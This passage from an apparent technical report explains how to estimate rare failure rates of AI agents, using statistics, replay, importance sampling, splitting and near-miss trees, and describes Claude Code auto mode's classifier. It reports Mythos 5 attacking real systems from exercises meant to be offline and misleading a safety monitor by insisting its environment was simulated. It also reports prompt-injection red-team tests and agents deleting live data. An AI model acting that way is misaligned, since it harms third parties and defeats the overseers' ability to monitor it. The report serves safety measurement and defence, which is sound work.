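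Any of these denominators would give a reasonable forecast if the mix of runs stayed the same, because doubling every kind of transcript should roughly double the incidents. The choice matters when the mix changes. If a laboratory doubled only its attack exercises, a forecast based on the rate per transcript would barely rise, while one based on the rate per exercise would double.

The count also depends on what is being estimated. All the incidents happened because one supplier's exercises were online when they should have been sealed. Someone estimating how often a supplier misconfigures its exercises might count that as one event. The interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

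The estimate also depends on how the event is defined. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. The case therefore probably counts as "a model takes unauthorised action against a real system", but it does not count as "a model reaches the internet from an environment that should be sealed". Under the first definition, the denominator would also have to include the institute's runs.

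### Incidents that nobody noticed

Before 23 July, Anthropic had counted no such incidents. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Assuming that all 141,006 runs were free of incidents would have given an upper bound of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. The review then found three incidents, which made the central estimate equal to that upper bound.

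If reviewers detect a share d of incidents, the expected observed count is npd, so the bound on p has to be divided by d. For example, if users report only half of the deletions that the company's agents cause, a month without a report is compatible with six deletions rather than three.

Measuring d is the hard part. The company could plant known cases in the logs and count how many the reviewers find. It could also compare the review with an independent record, such as a nightly inventory of the files outside its agents' workspaces, which would reveal deletions that no user reported.

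Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. That suggests a detection rate of 75%, but with only four cases the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. The fourth incident was in a set of runs that the search did not include, so counting it means adding those runs to the denominator. If that set was small, four incidents give a rate of about 2.8 per 100,000 runs, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3.

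Some incidents are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested a monitor designed to catch recklessness and sabotage on the PyPI transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions. Planted cases would therefore overstate the detection rate unless some contained an equally persuasive excuse.

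Finding zero incidents, even in a careful search, does not by itself put an upper bound on the failure rate. In August 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To calculate an upper bound from that result, readers would need to know how many runs were scanned and roughly what fraction of incidents the scan would have caught.

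### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with no failures in a known number of attempts. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each of the agent's actions may proceed, instead of asking the user. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test it with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

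If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario used the same attack, and repeating an attack that the model reliably resists adds little information. If each scenario's attack either always works or never does, the test contains only 72 observations and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

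n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of attempts per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. Because no attempt succeeded, the results contain no information about r, so a cautious reader should use 4%. If a company's agents encountered 1,000 such attacks a month, the difference would be between at most four successes and at most about 40. Testing three models does not help much, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

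Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Those were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks tuned against the newer models might succeed more often. The tested attacks did succeed in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automatic reviewer.

The test also gives little information about how much auto mode contributed. Without it, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 with auto mode on. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred with it off. Anthropic does have other evidence that auto mode stops dangerous commands.

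### Adding what engineers already believe

A confidence bound uses only the record, but engineers usually know more than that. For instance, they may know that most agents have no permission to delete live data. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The engineer starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and then uses the record to shift it towards the rates that make that record more likely. The result is called the posterior.

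Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a gamma distribution as the prior. For a failure rate λ, its density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), and its average is a/b. After x incidents in an exposure of t, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. The new average is

(a + x) / (b + t)

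The prior therefore works much like an earlier record of a incidents in b actions.

Suppose one engineer at the company starts with a = 1 and b = 10 million, for an average rate of one in 10 million. A more confident colleague also starts with a = 1 but sets b at 10 billion, for an average of one in 10 billion. After a clean month, the first engineer's estimate halves to one in 20 million, while the colleague's falls by 0.1%. Both saw the same data, but their estimates now differ by a factor of 500 because they started with different priors.

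Even one deletion in the first month would only double the colleague's estimate, to about one in 5 billion, although the colleague's prior gave a deletion that month a chance of just one in a thousand. A sensible person would then suspect that the prior was wrong, a possibility the formula doesn't include.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer with no prior information. After a failure-free period t₀, this observer assigns a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to a further period t without failure. After one clean month, the chance of another clean month is 50%, and the chance of a clean year is 1/13, or about 8%. To be 99% sure that the next year will be clean, the company would need 99 clean years. This is less than the 300 years from the rule of three because it averages over all plausible failure rates, most of which are below the upper bound. Neither figure is of practical use to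 the company. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability must start with very strong beliefs. In their example, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe the claim already.

Few engineers can honestly specify a whole prior distribution for the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed since about 2011, requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than some value ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

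Suppose the company wants to show that its failure rate is no higher than a target T, which is larger than ε. The least favourable prior puts the engineer's confidence, θ, exactly at ε. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above T, where an unacceptable agent is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean actions, the confidence that the rate meets the target is at least

θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nT))

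The formula saves a lot of time when the target is modest. Say the company wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million, and its engineers are already 90% confident that it is below one in a billion. The formula requires about 83 million failure-free actions, which take eight months, while the rule of three requires 300 million, which take 30 months.

For the company's real target of 8.4 in 100 billion, the method helps much less. If the engineers start out 90% confident that the rate is ten times lower than the target, a year without incidents raises their confidence in meeting the target from 90% to only 90.1%. Reaching 95% takes about 83 years without incidents, or about 325 years if they start at 50%. Nearly all the assurance comes from whatever justified the initial 90%, so that needs its own evidence.

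### The limits of testing

Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

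Littlewood and Strigini then examined several ways of shortening the test. One is to extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers fix bugs. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

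Redundancy can keep a single faulty program from doing harm, for example by having three separately written programs vote on every output. Estimates of the combined failure rate usually assume that the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli show that no feasible test can confirm this at the reliability required. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, any given pair should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

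The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, found that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

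The number of test miles needed depends heavily on the outcome being measured. RAND gives the American rates for 2015 as 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human injury rate. This is one reason to study less serious events when the worst ones are too rare to count.

Some of these obstacles have since become smaller. By early 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 56.7 million miles, enough to show a clear reduction in injury crashes but only about a fifth of the distance needed to judge the death rate. Formal proof has also advanced. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proof could not give practically complete assurance for any software problem. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, correctly implements its specification.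 No comparable proof exists for a language model's choice of actions, but engineers can prove properties of the conventional software that limits those actions.

The amount of testing required is less of an obstacle for agents than it was for aircraft. Butler and Finelli accepted that very high reliability can be tested when a system acts rarely in use but can run quickly in a test. Agents can work in thousands of simulated environments at once. If one simulated action cost a tenth of a cent, which is a guess, 36 billion actions would cost $36 million, which a large AI developer could afford.

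Making the simulation resemble real use is the harder problem. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another, and that still looks true of agents. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so running more of its existing tests would not have revealed how Mythos 5 behaved in one. Targeted searches for rare failures can use the same computing budget more efficiently, but they still depend on a realistic simulation.

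Frequent updates are another problem, because a record belongs to the version that produced it and developers now replace their models several times a year. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if n earlier products all met the requirement and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good models in a row therefore give an 86% chance that the sixth is good, which is far too low when the requirement is a 1% chance of any deletion in a year. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao (2020) extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is at least as good as the old one, which determines how much the old record counts, but they still need a reason for that confidence.

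Safety engineers have largely responded by avoiding the need for such extreme figures. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that systems should be designed so that their reliability can be analysed. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

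The company can do the same with a separate barrier that stops agents from deleting anything outside their workspaces. If the company tests the barrier with 30,000 attempted deletions and it blocks them all, the rule of three implies that it lets through at most one attempt in 10,000. A month without incidents before the barrier was installed limits harmful attempts to 3 in 10 million actions. Multiplying the two bounds gives 3 in 100 billion, which is below the 8.4 in 100 billion that the company needs. The company could show this with one month of records and 30,000 tests, instead of 300 years of records.

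That multiplication is valid only if the test attempts resemble the agents' own and the barrier has not changed since the test. Thirty thousand attempts to delete files by their ordinary paths would not have covered the Windows folder links. If someone later switches the barrier off by mistake, every attempt gets through, as happened with the internet connection in Irregular's exercises.

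## Estimating failures too rare to have been observed

A record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but halving that limit takes a record twice as long. To use more than a count of incidents, researchers can replay old work with a new model, measure how close a model came to a harmful output, or count how often the early steps of an accident occur. Methods that extrapolate further beyond the data depend more on assumptions that can't be checked against it.

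### Replaying real traffic

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it old work and see what it does. OpenAI calls its version of this Deployment Simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
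3. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new kinds.
4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast, and compare it with the real rate after release.

OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If the two systems had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

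Simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model did about as well overall. When Williams and colleagues compared the two forecasts for GPT-5.4, the replay was closer for only 11 of 20 kinds. It did better where a forecast matters most, and was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

Models also rarely classify a replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. This matters because a model may act differently when it treats its environment as simulated, as Mythos 5 did during Anthropic's security exercises.

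Agents are harder to replay because their commands change things. If an unreleased model acted on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator could consult the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI tested this method on about 120,000 runs by its employees' coding agents. A third model was given pairs of one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the error rate was only 11.6%.

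OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. One message to an agent can start a whole run of actions, so the limit per action is lower. At the running example's rate of one deletion in 100,000 runs, a replay of 120,000 runs would have a 70% chance of producing at least one deletion. The company's target of 8.4 deletions in 100 billion actions is one in about 120 million runs, which is far too rare for the method to measure.

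Even the 70% figure depends on the simulated tools reproducing the conditions that lead to a deletion. In the September 2026 case, a copy of the project's code in a sealed container would probably not have included the live files behind the folder links, so a replay could have run the same command and recorded no harm.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A request that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it without waiting for the behaviour to occur, because the model's chance of writing a particular harmful sentence is the product of its probabilities for each token in that sentence.

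Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse queries than any in the test. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

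log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries.

If p is written as 10^(−k), the assumption is that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (k = 4). The factor is then two thirds, so the line predicts k = 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, or about one in 460, and k = 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or about one in 60. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

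Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a risky model look safe.

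They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Choosing such answers is closer to an agent's behaviour than answering a chemistry question, but the model still takes no action.

A line through ten points can only describe the kinds of failure that produced them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works out how often a test will miss a rare kind altogether. If a share ε of all cases belongs to that kind, the chance that m test cases include none of them while N real cases include at least one is

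(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose one run in 100,000 involves an unusual storage system that the agent mishandles. If the company tests 1,000 runs and then carries out 1.2 million in a year, there is a 99% chance that the problem will occur during the year without having appeared in the test. In that case, a forecast made from the test would be based entirely on runs that don't involve the storage system.

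Later work has mainly improved the measurements that go into the forecast. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any answer that a judging model would call harmful. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, which stood in for deployment, with good results. But this simulated deployment was only about twice the size of the test, so the result provides little evidence about a deployment a thousand times larger.

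### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Angell and colleagues obtained their estimates by importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They studied a second model that fails often, then corrected for the difference between the two models.

Let y be a complete output and p(y) the probability that the original model produces it. Let h(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate μ is the total probability of all harmful outputs:

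μ = Σ p(y) h(y)

Now let q(y) be the probability that the second model produces the same output. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y)

This is an average over the outputs of the second model. Researchers can therefore draw N outputs from that model and estimate μ as

(1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ), where w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

The ratio w is the output's weight. Suppose the original model causes harm once in a million outputs and the altered one does so once in ten. If the alteration made every harmful output 100,000 times more likely, each of those outputs would have a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimate would be 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Finding 100 harmful outputs from the original model would take about 100 million samples.

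The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong, because the weights are often unstable. An output's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 117 after 50 tokens and about 5 × 10^20 after 500.

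Uneven amplification is harder to notice. Suppose the original model can delete data in two ways, each with a chance of one in two million. The altered model deletes data the first way in 20% of its outputs but the second way only once in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 outputs will almost never include the second way, so the estimate will be about one in two million, half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will show that it is wrong. In about one test in 10,000, the second way will appear once with a weight of 5, and the estimate will jump to one in 200. Almost every individual estimate is therefore too low, even though these rare overestimates make the long-run average correct.

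Angell and colleagues altered their models by activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state to make it less likely to refuse. They tested five openly available models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely token at each step. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the rates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

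In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalise it for drifting too far from the original, which keeps the importance weights from becoming extreme. They tested this on more than 300 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were a chosen token appearing within 10 to 50 tokens of text.

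Researchers can check estimates of how likely a language model is to write a chosen token, even if it never writes it. The model assigns that token some probability at every step of an ordinary text, and averaging those probabilities across many texts gives an accurate reference value without waiting for a one-in-a-billion event. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. Each estimate used only 128 samples, after training on 38,400. At that accuracy, an estimate for a one-in-a-billion event could be anywhere from one in 15 billion to about one in 70 million.

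Yang and colleagues found that a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by repeatedly changing existing texts, recorded no events rarer than about one in 100,000. Their own method worked less well when an event could happen in many ways. For events that required three tokens in any order, it reduced the computing needed by at most a factor of 11, compared with more than 800 for the rarer single-token events.

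In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested the approach on security flaws in short pieces of code, a kind of failure that matters in practice. They took two versions of a model, one with more security training than the other, and extrapolated from the more trained version past the less trained one to get a model less safe than either. On some tasks this amplified model seldom made the same mistakes as the original, and reweighting its outputs gave estimates of the failure rate that were up to almost 80 times too low.

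Reichherzer and colleagues therefore preferred to measure how quickly the failure rate changed as they strengthened the amplification, then extrapolate that trend back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, and the worst was about eight times too low. This method avoids the risk of missing a kind of failure, but it assumes that the trend stays straight on a logarithmic scale, which may not hold if the extrapolation goes too far.

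### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and divides the path to the event into stages. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes these intermediate stages as gateways, which a simulation reaches far more often than the event itself. If harm requires passing through stages B₁ to B_M in order, then

P(harm) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ given B₁) × … × P(harm given B_M)

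When a simulated run reaches a gateway, researchers save its state and continue several copies of it separately. This gives them many attempts at the next stage without repeating the earlier ones.

Suppose an irreversible deletion in the running example happens like this, with invented probabilities. One run in 50 takes place in a workspace with a link to an outside folder. In one in 20 of those runs, the agent deletes a whole folder that contains the link. One in 20 of those deletions follows the link out of the workspace, and in one in five of those cases no backup works. The product is

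1/50 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100,000

At 100 actions per run, this equals the example's assumed rate of one in 10 million per action. To estimate each factor from about 25 occurrences, the company would need roughly 2,400 partial runs, and the standard error of the product would be just under 40%. It would need to simulate about 680,000 complete runs to reach the same precision. The smaller number is enough only if the saved states are varied, because if all 25 came from one project, the estimate would apply only to that project.

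Anthropic did something similar for a single stage when it restarted its research model partway through an incident. The results suggest that the last factor in the product is high, but they don't measure the earlier ones.

Splitting requires a way to tell which runs are getting closer to harm, which is difficult for ordinary text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, had a small model write many stories in parallel and paused it at intervals to group similar unfinished stories, copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. They adjusted the stories' weights so that each group's total stayed the same, which makes the estimate correct on average however they form the groups.

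The precision of the estimate still depends on how the stories are grouped. For a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000, grouping unfinished stories by how toxic they already were was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, because an unfinished story may not show how it will end. Grouping them at first by the model's internal state was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even then, the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the probability being estimated.

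Splitting may work better on an agent's run than on a story, because a program can detect distinct events in the run, such as deleting a folder or following a link, and engineers can save the state of the test machine at each one.

Splitting also lets researchers change the definition of harm after collecting samples. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in this way, estimates that used the model's internal state stayed within about 2% of the reference value. Two methods that had steered sampling towards the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

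*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to rarer events in very small models of one to four layers. It estimated the chance that a random input would make a particular token the model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting had less bias than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate, but the earlier method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily. A company worried about irreversible losses may also prefer a method that overestimates.

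### Precursors and near misses

The company can estimate the same product from its own logs. A precursor is a less serious event that must happen, or often happens, before the harmful one. Engineers arrange precursors in an event tree, which starts with an initial condition and branches wherever something either stops the accident or fails to. This is the tree for the running example, with 100,000 runs a month.

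| What happens | Share of the previous step | Runs a month | Runs that go no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workspace has a link to an outside folder | 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| The agent deletes a folder containing the link | 1 in 20 | 100 | 95 |
| The deletion follows the link out of the workspace | 1 in 20 | 5 | 4 |
| No backup works | 1 in 5 | 1 | – |

Suppose that in its first month the company sees five deletions outside a workspace and recovers the data every time. Because it has seen no irreversible deletions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three a month but no lower bound above zero. The five recovered deletions give a 95% interval of 1.6 to 11.7 deletions outside a workspace a month. If one backup in five fails, the company should expect between 0.3 and 2.3 irreversible deletions a month. It therefore has good evidence that it will lose data within a year, even though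 it has lost none so far.

Nuclear engineers have used precursors this way for decades. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the problem in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, which had been running near full power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since run a programme that estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor core.

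Each probability in the tree applies only to runs that have reached that point. The company might learn from routine drills that one backup in five fails, but backups may fail far more often after the deletions in the tree. In the September 2026 case, the agent also damaged the project's stored history. If the links that expose live files also expose the backups, nearly all of the five monthly deletions could be permanent.

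A tree also covers only one route to the outcome. An agent might instead delete data because a script contains an empty variable, or because an attacker told it to. Each route needs its own tree, and the total leaves out any route that nobody thought of.

A fixed ratio of near misses to disasters is an unreliable substitute for the tree, because the ratio is the product of several conditional probabilities, and any of them can change. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If that ratio were stable, counting near misses would be enough to predict disasters.

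Suppose a new model deletes whole folders half as often but is twice as likely to follow links when it does. Folder deletions would fall from 100 a month to 50, but five a month would still reach outside the workspace, and one would still be permanent. The ratio of folder deletions to permanent losses would have fallen from 100 to 50, so the company might wrongly conclude from the drop in folder deletions that it had halved the risk.

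Repairs can also distort the ratio. Engineers tend to fix the causes of frequent near misses first, and those may not be the causes of the worst accidents. A more capable agent can distort it too, by making fewer clumsy attempts but completing more of the harmful ones. The ratio is most useful when near misses and disasters share a cause and differ only by chance, as when a backup happens to work and prevents a disaster. The same condition determines whether attempts blocked by a boundary can serve as near misses.

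### When the largest losses dominate

Even a perfect estimate of how often incidents happen would not give the expected cost, because one incident can cost more than all the others combined. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (x₀/x)^α

Here x₀ is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The average loss is αx₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

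Suppose each irreversible deletion costs at least $10,000 and α is 1.1. Half of all deletions would cost less than $19,000, but the average would be $110,000. With 12 deletions a year, the company would have a loss above about $96,000 roughly once a year, and losses above that level would account for 80% of the long-run cost. It would have a loss above $780,000 about once in ten years, and losses above that level would still account for 65% of the long-run cost. In most years, the average of the company's recorded losses would be well below the true average.

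If the company estimated α by fitting the curve to 12 past losses, the standard error would be about 0.3. The company could not tell whether α is above 1, and so would not know whether the formula gives a finite average.

Real losses have an upper limit, because an agent can destroy only what it can reach. When α is close to 1, this limit largely determines the average loss. The company would therefore learn more about its expected losses by working out the most its agents could destroy than by averaging past incidents.

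### How far these methods apply to agents

Of the four simulation and forecasting methods, researchers have tried only replay on full agent runs with tools.

| Method | Tried on | Smallest probabilities or largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Chat replies; about 120,000 coding-agent runs with simulated tools | About 1 in 200,000 messages |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Text answers; multiple-choice questions | Worst of up to 90,000 queries |
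| Importance sampling | Single answers; short code; up to 50 tokens of text | 1 in a billion, for chosen tokens |
| Splitting | Short stories; single answers; single tokens | 1 in a billion, in models of up to four layers |

In principle, importance sampling extends to agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations, and the same reasoning covers tools. If both models receive the same tool response, its probability appears in the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancels, so the weight depends only on the tokens the models wrote. But Angell and colleagues did not test the formula, and an agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, which would make the weights far less stable than in a 50-token text.

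The method also requires the model's token probabilities and usually its weights. A company that rents its agents from a developer generally has neither. It can still keep logs of precursors, replay old work and split simulated runs at saved points.

All these methods estimate the rate of an event that somebody has defined. Replay is a partial exception, because reviewers can search the replies for behaviour that nobody had listed. OpenAI found that such a search would have caught the calculator habit before release, but that habit was fairly common. Before July 2026, nobody at Anthropic was estimating how often its models would attack real companies during exercises that were supposed to be offline, so a better estimator would not have helped.

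The estimates also hold only while the model and its inputs stay as they were in the test. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick anyone. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Even a precise estimate for one wording would have been useless for the other. The company's developers will phrase the same request in thousands of ways, and each new version of the model may respond differently to all of them.

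## How much human and automated review lower the failure rate

The miss rate, m, of a guard such as a human approver or a classifier is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. If agents propose a harmful action with probability p, then

remaining failure rate = p × m

In the running example, the company's agents would permanently delete data 12 times a year without a guard. A guard that missed one harmful action in ten would leave 1.2 deletions a year. To meet the company's target of a 1% chance of any deletion in a year, the guard could miss only about one in 1,200.

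The formula works only if m is the guard's miss rate on the harmful actions that the company's own agents propose. Suppose ten of the 12 deletions come from commands that look dangerous, and the guard misses 5% of these. The other two come from commands that look harmless, and it misses 90% of those. That leaves 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 deletions a year. Using the miss rate from a test made up only of dangerous-looking commands would give an estimate of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6.

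A guard also has no effect on actions it never checks. If a share c of harmful actions reaches the guard, the overall miss rate is

1 − c(1 − m)

A perfect guard that checks 80% of harmful actions therefore still misses 20%.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier reviews them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives the order of the steps:

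1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow a particular command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead without review, and so do most edits to files in the project folder.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It starts with a fast filter, which answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
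4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the action does not run.

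The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier for a harmful action. Mythos 5 in effect did this when it repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and its statements misled Anthropic's monitor. Leaving out tool output also keeps hostile instructions in files and web pages from reaching the classifier.

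The disadvantage is that the classifier may not know what a command will affect. In the September 2026 case, the agent deleted folders that contained links to live files, and nothing in an ordinary delete command would have shown this. By August, Anthropic had added some facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a project contains unsaved work that a command might discard.

### The March 2026 tests

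Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Number | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
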